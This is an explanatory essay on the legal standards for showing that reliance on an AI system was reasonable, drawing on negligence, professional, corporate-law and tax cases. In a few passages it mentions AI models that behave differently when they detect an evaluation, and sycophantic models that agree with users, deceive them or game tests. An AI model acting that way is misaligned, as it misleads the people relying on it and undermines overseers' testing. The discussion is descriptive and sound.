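# Legal and practical standards for showing that reliance on an AI system was reasonable

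## What reasonable reliance means in law

Reasonable reliance, in law, means acting on someone else's statement, or on a system's output, with the care the law expects in the circumstances. Whether reliance was reasonable has long been a question for people who trusted a survey, an audit or a pressure gauge, and it now comes up for doctors who follow diagnostic software and police officers who follow a facial recognition match. The answer often determines who pays when the output was wrong. In the United States and England, the question arises mostly in negligence, a body of law that judges built case by case. The European Union adds legislation on AI systems and defective products to its member states' tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

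A Kentucky lawsuit is typical. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a facial recognition system matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, who invoked qualified immunity, which protects US officials whose conduct a reasonable officer could have thought lawful. In effect, the detective argued that a reasonable officer could have acted on the match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the police department's own policy treated a match as an investigative lead and never as proof of identity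 by itself.

These are still allegations, and the claim is for a constitutional violation, not negligence. But a court hearing a negligence claim would ask a very similar question about what else the detective should have done before acting.

Several organisations can be involved in producing a single output. The developer builds or trains the AI system. The vendor sells or licenses it, and may also be the developer. The deployer uses it in its own work. In another face recognition case, from Reno, Nevada, the deployer was a casino, and the police officer who made the arrest relied indirectly on the casino's system. The software had labelled Jason Killinger, a truck driver on a break, a "100% match" for a man whom the casino had barred for sleeping on the premises. In body camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*, the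 officer concedes that Killinger might have a double, but then returns to the match as his justification.

Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name on it. Lawyers would call that a red flag, a warning sign that makes further reliance unreasonable unless someone looks into it. The 100% figure was arguably another, since no algorithm can match a face with certainty, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The city may be liable as well as the officer. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) attributes the city's exposure to how it trained its police.

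### Negligence and the standard of care

Someone who sues in negligence has to establish four things: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. For example, a patient might sue a clinic that uses software to set drug doses after receiving too much of a drug.

- **Duty.** The clinic owed this patient care. That is easy to show for a clinic and its patient, and harder for a developer who has never heard of either.
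- **Breach.** The clinic's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of care against which a court judges whether conduct was negligent.
- **Causation.** The careless conduct brought about the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.
- **Loss.** The patient suffered an injury for which the law gives compensation.

None of these elements mentions technology. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found "no conceptual reason" why negligence should not apply to AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce's statements on English law carry weight but, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, do not bind courts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general law of this sort usually works better than new AI statutes, because legislators who write rules for a fast-moving technology have to guess how it will develop.

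Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, is less comfortable because specific AI failures are hard to foresee. A developer cannot predict which falsehood a language model will produce in reply to a new question, and a user cannot predict how an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, will pursue a loosely worded goal. One reply is that courts can ask whether the kind of failure was foreseeable, rather than the particular instance. For example, it is well known that models invent citations, even if nobody could foresee a particular one. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but it does not settle how to divide the blame between a user, a deployer and a developer, which is usually what the parties dispute.

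The best-known statement of how much care is enough concerns a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted some mooring lines in New York Harbor, and soon afterwards a group of barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand, writing in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

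B < P × L

(The printed opinion has the sign the wrong way round, but Hand's wording makes the meaning clear.) Because barges were constantly on the move and the days were short, the court thought it fair to expect a bargee to be on board during the working hours of daylight. It would not say the same of nights, and Hand wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

To apply the formula to the clinic with invented numbers, suppose that a pharmacist's check of each proposed dose costs £4, and that one proposal in 2,000 would cause £40,000 of harm. The expected loss is £40,000 ÷ 2,000 = £20 per proposal, so skipping the check is negligent under the formula. If only one proposal in 20,000 is dangerous, the expected loss falls to £2 and skipping the check is no longer negligent. In practice, a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents, so a pharmacist who catches half of the bad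 doses saves £10 per proposal in the riskier case, which is still more than the £4 the check costs.

Courts almost never have figures this clear, but the calculation shows why testing matters to a legal argument about trust. P depends on the system and the setting in which it is used, so a deployer that never measured it is poorly placed to argue that checking was not worth the money. In Reno, the estimate of P hardly mattered because B was the few seconds it takes to read a driving licence.

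A less discussed part of *Carroll Towing* concerns causation. The tug's men would have ignored the bargee had he protested about the lines, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and the barge's owner could recover all of the collision damage. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for help from two nearby tugs with pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A deployer that skipped human review (a person's check of an individual output before anyone acts on it) can similarly argue that the reviewer would have passed the output anyway. That is a decent argument if a reviewer could not have seen the error, but an awkward one for a company that has been telling its customers that a human checks everything.

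### The Bolam test for professionals

English courts judge a professional against other professionals. The rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a case about electroconvulsive therapy given without muscle relaxants or restraints. Expert witnesses testified that a significant part of the profession opposed using either, and many doctors believed that restraints could make fractures more likely. According to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, the judge told the jury that the standard for work requiring special skill is a person with the ordinary level of that skill, not the man on the Clapham omnibus, English law's stock figure for an ordinary person.

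The modern form of the test, set out in the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Under *Bolitho* (1997), a court may in rare cases reject that opinion because it cannot withstand logical analysis. Since *Montgomery* (2015), the test has not governed what doctors tell patients about material risks, because patients have the right to decide which risks to run.

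*McCulloch* shows that doctors still have considerable protection. A cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient who later died. She did not think they were a reasonable option because the patient was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of the condition they treat, and a responsible body of medical opinion agreed with her. The court found no negligence, even if other responsible doctors would have offered the drugs. The appeal was Scottish, but 1COR QMLR's *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* (2023) notes that the English Court of Appeal has reached the same conclusion.

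A radiologist who relies on software to read scans would therefore want to show that responsible colleagues do the same. This could be hard if the tool has been on the market for only six months, and those colleagues may have trusted it solely because of the vendor's demonstration. Under *Bolitho*, a judge can find that reason inadequate, but may not do so often, since the Supreme Court describes the power as one for rare cases.

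### Whose reliance is in issue

Lawyers argue about reliance from both sides of the courtroom, and the word does different work on each.

In American law, someone who loses money by believing a false statement may sue the person who made it for negligent misrepresentation (called negligent misstatement in English law). The usual formulation is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many state courts have adopted. The text quoted by the Tennessee Courts covers people who supply false information in the course of business to guide others in their business transactions. They are liable for the money others lose through "justifiable reliance" on the information if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. In a typical case, reproduced by FindLaw, the contractor Bilt-Rite sued an architectural firm that had said its plans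 needed only normal building methods. The plans needed special methods, and construction costs rose substantially.

The claimant carries the whole burden here. UNC School of Government's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2020), a model instruction for North Carolina juries, lists six things to prove:

1. The defendant supplied the information in the course of business, to the claimant or to a limited group that included the claimant.
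2. The defendant intended them to rely on it, or knew that a client intended this.
3. The information was false.
4. The defendant had not taken reasonable care over it.
5. The claimant actually relied on it, and was justified in doing so.
6. The reliance caused financial loss.

A false output is only one of the six items. The "limited group" requirement could also be an obstacle for someone suing over a chatbot that answers anyone.

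Under the same instruction, reliance is justified if a reasonable person using ordinary care would have relied on the information or would not have discovered that it was false. North Carolina's Supreme Court has set a strict standard: "Reliance is not reasonable if a plaintiff fails to make any independent investigation", unless something prevented one. A later appeal decision accepts a limited investigation where the defendant's own reasonable assurances encouraged the claimant's trust. In a case about a house with no connection to the city sewer, the state's Court of Appeals saw no need for a separate defence of contributory negligence (carelessness by the claimant), since a jury that had found the reliance justified could not sensibly find it careless.

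A defendant, by contrast, offers its trust in a competent source as evidence that it took care and so committed no breach. Sued by the overdosed patient, the clinic argues that it chose a reputable system, tried it out and saw no sign of trouble. It may well also complain that the vendor misled it, but that is a separate claim against the vendor.

According to Yao, a professional who takes a specialist's advice has a duty to "cross-examine" it: to exercise independent judgment, catch obvious errors and ask when something is unclear. This duty presupposes that the specialist, or the software, has provided enough information to make questioning possible. A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. They can still argue that they had good grounds to trust the system, and set out those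 grounds.

The patient has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the clinic was careless. In ordinary negligence, the burden moves to the clinic only if it alleges that the patient was careless too. In practice, though, the clinic has the test results, the logs and the vendor contract, and if it produces none of them, a court may hold that against it. The clinic could use the same evidence in a claim against the vendor. If it never tested the software, it has a weak answer to the patient and, for much the same reason, a weak claim that it was justified in believing the vendor.

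### Validation, monitoring and evaluation

Most of what goes into that file comes from three activities, which are easy to illustrate without any computers.

Validation is testing, usually before use, whether a system performs well enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. If a bakery checks a new oven thermometer at bread-baking temperatures against one it knows to be accurate, it has validated the thermometer for bread. It has learned little about the thermometer's accuracy at the much lower temperatures used for meringues. The Florence police policy made a similar distinction between purposes when it accepted face matches as a source of leads but not as proof of identity.

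Monitoring means checking whether a system in use still performs as validated. Thermometers drift, so the bakery repeats its comparison every month. An AI system can go wrong without drifting if the vendor changes the model or users start asking for different things.

An evaluation, a term used more in AI research than in law, is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. An everyday example is a driving test, in which an examiner sets every candidate the same manoeuvres and marks the result. A well-known flaw of driving tests is that people drive better with an examiner in the car. Some AI models can also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do.

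People who build, sell or use AI systems need to know whether a court or regulator will accept a validation report, a certificate, a log of human reviews or a vendor's promise as proof of care. People who worry about AI safety also want to know whether the demand for proof leads anyone to test for alignment-relevant failures, in which the system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, for instance by flattering users, deceiving them, gaming a test or exceeding its task. It might not. For example, if dosing software calculates a thousand doses correctly, that is good evidence about its arithmetic but almost no evidence about whether it would go along with a doctor who confidently suggested the wrong drug.

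## Relying on human experts, and whether an AI system can count as one

Long before AI, courts had to decide when people may rely on an expert who turns out to be wrong. A company director isn't expected to redo the auditor's work, but can't simply sign whatever the auditor presents. Judges and legislators have developed fairly precise tests for such reliance in company law, tax and securities regulation.

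The most influential rule comes from Delaware, where about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and if the person was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Skadden (2014) warns that the protection is weaker than "fully protected" suggests, because the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Rural Metro* decision leaves a gap even for conscientious directors.

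Other bodies of law have similar rules, but they differ in who has to prove what.

| Setting | Who relies on whom | What good reliance achieves | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | Directors on officers and chosen experts | Protection from personal liability | The shareholder must show that the reliance was defective |
| US tax penalties | Taxpayers on advisers | No penalty for negligence | The taxpayer |
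| US securities law | Directors and underwriters on auditors | A defence when a prospectus is false | The director or underwriter |
| German company law | Managers on legal advisers | No blame for a mistake about the law | The manager |

A thin file could therefore be enough for a Delaware director and fatal for a taxpayer.

### Competence and selection

*Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r* (2000) contains the standard American test for tax advice. Several doctors' companies paid into benefit plans that bought life insurance, and deducted the payments from their taxable income. Most of the money was not buying insurance. Of one $9,906 premium, about $1,690 paid for that year's cover, and the rest went into a balance that the doctor expected to get back. The US Tax Court disallowed the excess deductions and upheld a 20% penalty for negligence. To escape such a penalty by pointing to advice,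 a taxpayer has to prove three things:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary information, and it was accurate.
3. The taxpayer really did rely on the adviser's judgment, in good faith.

The doctors failed on all three. Their adviser, Mr. Cohen, was an insurance agent who had apparently never claimed to be a tax professional, and he wasn't one. Accountants had prepared the doctors' tax returns, but this did not help the doctors' case, because an accountant who prepares a return has not necessarily formed an opinion on every item in it.

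Securities law defines expertise just as narrowly. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the securities to investors) can plead due diligence when they are sued over errors in a prospectus. For the parts that rest on an expert's authority, they need only show that they believed them and had no reasonable ground not to. For everything else, they must show that they made a reasonable investigation. *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, a 1968 case in the Southern District of New York, concerned a builder of bowling alleys that had sold bonds to the public in 1961 with a prospectus full of errors. Some defendants argued that the whole prospectus was expert work because lawyers had drafted it. The judge held that the only experts were the auditors, and that the only expert part was the accounts they had certified, which stopped at the end of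 1960. An outside director named Auslander had assumed that the auditors stood behind all the figures, but he had a defence only for the 1960 accounts.

Auslander's mistake is very easy to repeat with a general-purpose language model. The model can answer questions about tax, insurance and bowling alleys in the same assured tone, and its output may not show which figures are certified. It has no professional licence, so evidence of its competence has to come from validation on the task users would rely on it for.

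Careful selection is easier to apply to AI systems. A deployer can compare several systems, check who tested them and on what, and record why it chose one. A client would usually know if a law firm replaced their lawyer, but a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the deployer's recorded reasons may no longer apply. Outdated information was also part of the problem in BarChris. Grant, the director and lawyer who drafted the prospectus, copied large portions from earlier ones, and some statements that had been accurate in January were wrong by May.

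### What the expert was told

German law is particularly explicit that managers who rely on expert advice must supply the facts behind it. The Federal Court of Justice decided the *ISION* case on 20 September 2011, and *Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010 2011* (2012) covers it among its rulings on the liability of company boards. To escape blame for a legal mistake, a manager must give a full account of the company's circumstances, with the necessary documents, to an independent professional who is qualified for the question, and then subject the answer to a careful plausibility check. If the manager does all this, the adviser's error does not count as the manager's own.

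BarChris's treasurer, Kircher, tried to shift responsibility to the experts. He argued that the facts were all in the company's books, where the lawyers and auditors could have found them, and that he had answered their questions truthfully. The judge did not believe he had been frank. Even complete frankness would not have excused him, because he knew facts that made the prospectus wrong and could not ignore them.

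The deployer of an AI system usually supplies its information by wording the question, attaching documents and connecting databases. A company that argues in its defense that the system "had access to all our files" is making Kircher's argument. It may be in a worse position than he was, because a human adviser who lacks an important figure will normally ask for it, while a model may produce an answer using an assumed value. Judges have similarly told taxpayers who blame tax-preparation software that its results depend on what the user typed in.

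On the other hand, proving what an AI adviser was told could be much simpler. Years after a telephone call, a client and a lawyer may honestly disagree about what the client disclosed. A deployer that keeps its logs can produce the exact question and every attachment.

### Independence

Cohen stood to make money from the insurance plans, and most of the doctors knew it. Under *Neonatology*, it may be unreasonable to rely on insiders, on promoters and their sales material, or on an adviser with a conflict of interest that the taxpayer knew or should have known about. The Tax Court thought educated physicians should have consulted a tax professional because the promised benefits were "simply too good to be true". *ISION* also requires an independent adviser. Section 141(e) has no such requirement, which would be hard to reconcile with its coverage of reliance on the company's own employees.

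An AI system may not be independent even though it earns no commission. Its vendor earns money when customers keep using it, and training that rewards users' approval can produce a model that tends to agree with them. The law on conflicts of interest does not fit this sycophancy well. The doctors could have asked Cohen who paid him, but a user of a sycophantic model has no equivalent question to ask. The user sees only that the model agrees, and people rarely complain about agreement.

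One practical substitute is to repeat the question with wording that leads the model toward a different answer. If a finance director asks a model to confirm that $55 a share is a fair price and it does, the director can start a new conversation and ask it to confirm that $55 is too low. If the model agrees with both claims, neither answer is strong evidence. The check takes minutes, and as sycophancy becomes better known, a court could decide that a careful user should have known to try it. A second product built on the same underlying model does not provide an independent opinion.

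### Good faith and red flags

On 20 September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a Delaware company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting called without notice of its subject. They had no documents, only a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, about a merger agreement he had not read. The chief financial officer, Romans, then told them that $55 was within a fair range, and no director asked how he had reached that view.

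If the directors had asked, the chief financial officer would presumably have explained that his calculations were rough and were meant to show whether a buyer could finance the purchase from the company's cash flow, not what the company was worth. Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had used the same kind of calculation to arrive at the price he suggested to the buyer. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that neither man's presentation qualified as a report under section 141(e). A report has to be pertinent to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". The court did not require an outside valuation and would have accepted a proper one from management.

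Romans's sums show a problem that is also common with AI. They had no obvious flaw as an answer to the question he had set himself, but the error was to use the result for another purpose. Police make the same error when they treat a lead from face recognition as an identification.

Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for carelessness, and considers liability on those facts unlikely today. The court's treatment of The Walt Disney Company 15 years later is probably a better guide. In 1995 Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president on a contract that paid him a large sum if he left early without being at fault. He left after about 14 months, with a package the plaintiffs valued at over $140 million. The board's pay consultant, Graef Crystal, said publicly that nobody had added up the cost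 of the severance terms and that he wished he had made a spreadsheet.

Chief Justice Veasey, in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), held that an expert's hindsight does not defeat the board's protection. Shareholders have to allege specific facts, and he gave six examples of what those facts might show:

- The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
- They relied in bad faith.
- They had no reasonable basis for thinking that the advice fell within the expert's competence.
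- The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame for that.
- The missing point was material, available and so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.
- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The judges found that the allegations in the Disney complaint were not specific enough, but allowed the shareholders to try again. They accepted that the size of the payout was material and that somebody could have calculated it, but this was not sufficient. The ruling suggests that Delaware law leaves considerable room for honest mistakes.

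Securities law is stricter. Before WorldCom collapsed, banks sold its bonds to the public in two offerings, which Weil's *Worldcom And Beyond* puts at about $5 billion in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001. In *In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), investors argued that the banks had done almost no investigation and had ignored red flags that cast doubt even on the audited accounts, such as discrepancies in the company's expense-to-revenue ratio, an example given in LSD.law's case brief. The banks replied that they were entitled to rely on the audit because WorldCom's management had hidden the fraud from nearly everyone, including the auditor.

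The argument is reasonable, but the judge largely refused to rule for the banks before trial. Reliance on audited accounts "may not be blind", as quoted by Proskauer (2005), and red flags can remove the protection that an expert's signature normally provides.

The judge in *BarChris* would not have required Grant to audit his client's figures, but he did expect him to check what was easy to verify. The prospectus put unfilled orders at $6.9 million, which was about $4.5 million too high, and Grant never asked to see the contracts.

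The German plausibility check seems similar. A manager without legal training cannot redo a lawyer's analysis, but can notice if the answer addresses a different question, overlooks an important document or contradicts itself. The same checks work on an AI system's output. But a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one, so judging whether the reasoning sounds sensible is a weak check, and it is better to open the cited contract. It is also a red flag if the system gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Human experts seldom reveal this kind of inconsistency, mostly because people rarely ask them a question more than once.

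Good faith also requires that the person actually relied on the advice. The doctors in *Neonatology* claimed to have relied on lawyers' opinion letters, but none could show that a competent, independent tax professional had written such a letter, let alone that they had read it. An AI log would settle such a dispute, though not always in the user's favour. If it shows that a manager asked the same question six times until the system gave the answer the manager wanted, the manager will have trouble claiming to have trusted the system.

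### Is an AI system a "person"?

However well an AI system performs in tests, directors can rely on it as an expert under section 141(e) only if it fits the words "any other person". Section 141(b) requires each director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, but section 141(e) omits "natural" when it describes the experts on whom directors may rely. The broader wording covers investment banks and law firms. It is much harder to extend it to a bank's software, which cannot sign an engagement letter or answer a lawsuit.

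Mojica, in *AI In The C-Suite*, argues that AI systems fit none of the statute's categories because they have no professional credentials, cannot give sworn assurances and cannot be sanctioned for misconduct. She writes that all the cases so far involved information that humans had gathered and produced. Cowger (2023), in *Corporate Fiduciary Duty in the Age of Algorithms*, also concludes that statutes granting immunity do not cover a director's use of AI.

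The opposite reading depends more on the statute's purpose than on its wording. The legislature wanted directors to use specialised knowledge that they lack, and a well-validated model may supply it better than a mediocre consultant. Delaware courts have also interpreted "report" liberally to cover informal investigations by company officers. Section 141(e) also protects reliance on the "records of the corporation" without mentioning who made them, so a director could try to get around the word "person" by arguing that an AI-generated risk report in the company's files is a record. That may work for routine figures from an accounting system, but it would be strange if saving a chatbot's opinion in those files let a board safely rely on it.

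Treating AI as a tool, and a human or a company as the expert, fits the statute's text better. Suppose a chief financial officer uses a model to prepare a forecast and presents it to the board. The directors are relying on an officer's report, which the statute expressly covers. The natural reading is that the conditions about expert competence and careful selection apply only to outsiders. Still, the officer has to understand the forecast. Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report because he was basically uninformed about the document he was describing, and an officer who presents an analysis without being able to explain it is in much the same position.

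The vendor is a less convincing expert. It is at least a legal person, and it may know the system thoroughly, but knowing how a forecasting model works is different from knowing whether one company should buy another. The vendor also sells the product, which in a tax case would put it uncomfortably close to Cohen, and its marketing claims raise separate problems.

Mojica raises the harder case of directors who rely on a human expert who relied on AI. An investment bank's valuation is still the bank's opinion even if a model drafted it, so the directors probably keep their protection if they chose the bank carefully and saw nothing wrong. A board that knows its advisers use AI heavily might be expected to ask how they check the results, since the directors in *Van Gorkom* were faulted largely for not asking obvious questions.

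Directors who lost the protection of section 141(e) would still have the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A plaintiff has to show at least gross negligence to overcome that presumption. Cowger would deny directors this protection too when they simply defer to an AI system. That seems too broad if it covers a board that tested the system and questioned its answer, but a board that did neither would be much like Trans Union's.

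### The Caremark duty to oversee

Directors also have a duty to supervise what the company does between board meetings, and they increasingly use AI to do it. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996), and Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* sets out the two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to put in place a reasonable system for reporting risks to the board, or they can have such a system and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its red flags. Both require bad faith, meaning a sustained failure to exercise oversight or a conscious disregard of a known risk, so an honest error is not a breach even if it is costly.

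The law is this lenient because Delaware wants directors to take business risks, and because almost any board will look, after a disaster, as though it missed a warning. After *Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers, the legislature passed section 102(b)(7), which allows a company's charter to remove directors' liability for damages when they were merely careless. Such clauses are now standard. But a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, and Delaware courts treat bad faith in oversight as disloyalty, so shareholders seeking damages usually have to prove bad faith. These limits do not affect outsiders whom the company injures. An overdosed patient can still sue the clinic for ordinary negligence, even if the clinic's directors owe their shareholders nothing.

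Companies now use AI to watch for fraud, security breaches and regulatory violations, and to filter internal complaints. The software therefore helps determine which warnings reach the board. Mojica imagines a system that catches only 40% of illegal kickbacks. The directors might well escape liability, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received.

Matera accepts this, but in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) he points to warnings about the monitoring system itself, such as a model's declining performance, a falling number of alerts, or whistleblower complaints about matters the system never flagged. Directors who learn of these and do nothing are closer to conscious disregard. If the board in Mojica's example had received a validation report containing the 40% figure and carried on as before, its position would be much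 worse.

That gives boards an uncomfortable incentive not to commission the report, since they then never learn the figure. The first branch of *Caremark* limits this incentive somewhat. Matera thinks courts will look for validation and periodic review as signs of a good-faith effort, especially when AI handles a risk central to the business. He bases this partly on *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty more strictly to such a risk, contaminated food at an ice cream maker. But a board can meet a good-faith standard with fairly modest testing, and the doctrine doesn't specifically require it to test for deception or sycophancy.

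Officers are more exposed than directors in one respect, because section 141(e) protects only directors and members of board committees. Officers still owe oversight duties within their own areas, as the Court of Chancery held in *McDonald's*, and a chief technology or compliance officer is likely to see the first signs that a model is failing.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported on 14 May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim about a board's failure to oversee AI risk, so it was still unknown how judges there would apply any of this to AI. The advice boards receive on model validation and drift is extrapolated from cases about other products, such as ice cream and aircraft.

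## Relying on software, instruments and computer records

People rely every day on machines such as cash registers, breath testers and accounting programs, and courts generally assume that these machines work. This assumption saves a great deal of time, but it puts anyone who disputes a machine's output at a serious disadvantage. American tax cases show this on a small scale.

### Blaming the tax program

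The 20% penalty that the doctors in *Neonatology* had to pay also applies to people who prepare their own returns. They can avoid it by proving that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which depends mostly on how hard they tried to get the tax right. Many have argued that using a tax program showed enough effort.

In *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the U.S. Tax Court upheld a penalty on Michael Bunney for leaving a $64,054 gain on the sale of his home off his 1993 return and deducting $11,000 for buying a horse. Bunney pointed out that the return was complicated and that he had used software to prepare it, but the judge answered that such software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". He avoided a penalty on part of a withdrawal from his retirement accounts only because the legal question was new and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had taken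 an inconsistent position on it.

Blaming tax software for errors became a popular excuse in 2009, when Timothy Geithner, the nominee for Treasury Secretary, implied that TurboTax had caused mistakes in his own returns. The IRS waived his penalties. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) describes how other taxpayers then tried the same defence and lost. One of them, Aileen Lam, cited a Wikipedia article about Geithner. She had claimed rental losses on a property where her father lived rent-free, and had treated trading losses as business losses. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), the U.S. Tax Court accepted that her mistakes were honest but rejected her defence, because she had not consulted a tax professional or looked at the IRS website, and nothing was wrong with the program.

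Luis Bulas also failed with a software defence. According to Taxgirl's *Tax Court Rules Bathroom Deduction All Wet* (2011), he was an accountant who had worked for the IRS for seven years, which made it hard for him to claim confusion. He had deducted the cost of a bathroom that he said was exclusively for his business, but he testified that his children and guests also used it.

In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court spared Kurt Olsen, a government patent attorney, a $1,859 penalty for an error he made while using tax software. His wife had received interest from a trust, along with a tax form the couple had never seen before, so he upgraded to a more sophisticated version of his program. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake entering the remaining information, and the interest did not appear where it should have on the return. He then reviewed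 the return with the program's checking features but still missed the error. The judge believed him and treated the mistake as an isolated transcription error.

Lam and Olsen were both honest, and neither showed that the software was faulty. But Olsen knew the interest was taxable and was trying to report it, while Lam had misunderstood which losses she could claim and where. She could have learned this from the IRS's instructions. Olsen had also checked his work, which seems to matter even when the mistake is purely clerical. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* describes *Busch v. Commissioner*, in which a couple had paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but their program did not accept cents and recorded $2,120,125. The program's design contributed to the error, but anyone who glanced at the return would have seen it. Tax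 Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* reports that the couple's failure to review the return weakened their defence.

Marr thinks the court was wrong to excuse Olsen, partly because the facts did not fit a defence of blaming the software. That description is fair, but it arguably supports the result, because Olsen admitted making a typing error and the tax regulations treat an isolated error of that kind as consistent with reasonable cause. The opinion is not a precedent for other cases.

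A 2025 case about a car auction business is probably more instructive for a company that deploys AI, because the taxpayer blamed the program itself. American businesses must file a Form 8300 when a customer pays them more than $10,000 in cash. Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest had broken this rule before and bought specialised software to help it comply. The IRS found that the company had still missed many forms in 2016 and imposed penalties of $118,140.

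*Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (Gray Reed, 2025) reports that the judge rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause, so the defence exists in principle. But the company could say only that there "may have been" a failure. It had no evidence about how it had installed the program, trained its staff or checked the results. The record did not show whether the program had failed to create the missing forms or somebody had failed to file them.

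The company also had a warning, because the software prepared only 116 forms in 2016, 45% fewer than the 212 the company had recorded in 2014. Ling, in *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, notes that the company assumed the program was working because it was "generating some information returns". The judge thought the company should have realized from the drop that it was not. The company could have noticed the drop by comparing two totals, without understanding the code, and a deployer of an AI system can monitor the system in much the same way.

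A taxpayer who blames the program needs some evidence of a programming flaw or a specific error in its instructions, according to JD Supra. Such evidence is usually hard for a customer to get because the vendor has the code and the bug reports. In effect, the court presumes that the user made the mistake, which was probably true in most of these cases.

### Chatbots that give tax advice

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether bad advice from a chatbot can excuse a tax penalty. Tax judges have mostly dealt with chatbots as a source of invented case citations. In *Clinco* (2026), Judge Holmes warned that such citations can make a taxpayer's case collapse, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*. A British judge facing the same problem said that people should not rely on the accuracy of AI without checking it, as Scottish Legal News reports in *AI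 chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC*. Both judges were discussing court filings, and a tax return raises a somewhat different question.

Official guidance from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026), tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated advice and reminds them that they are responsible for their returns. It cites an informal newspaper test in which two tax companies' chatbots gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers to 16 complex questions up to half the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so the test is weak evidence about current ones. *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* (Wood, 2026) attributes to the Advocate the view that reliance on AI advice is unlikely to be reasonable unless a professional has vetted it, which is a stronger claim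 than the Advocate's page makes.

The reasoning in *Bunney* does not fit chatbots well. A conventional tax program applies fixed rules to what the user types, so a wrong return usually begins with a wrong entry. A chatbot can give the wrong answer even when the user's facts are complete and accurate. That weakens the case for blaming the user, but the user still has to prove reasonable cause. A chatbot is also not the competent professional that *Neonatology* requires. *Olsen* may offer a better model. Someone who gave the chatbot all the facts, saved the conversation and checked the answer against the IRS's instructions would at least have evidence of effort.

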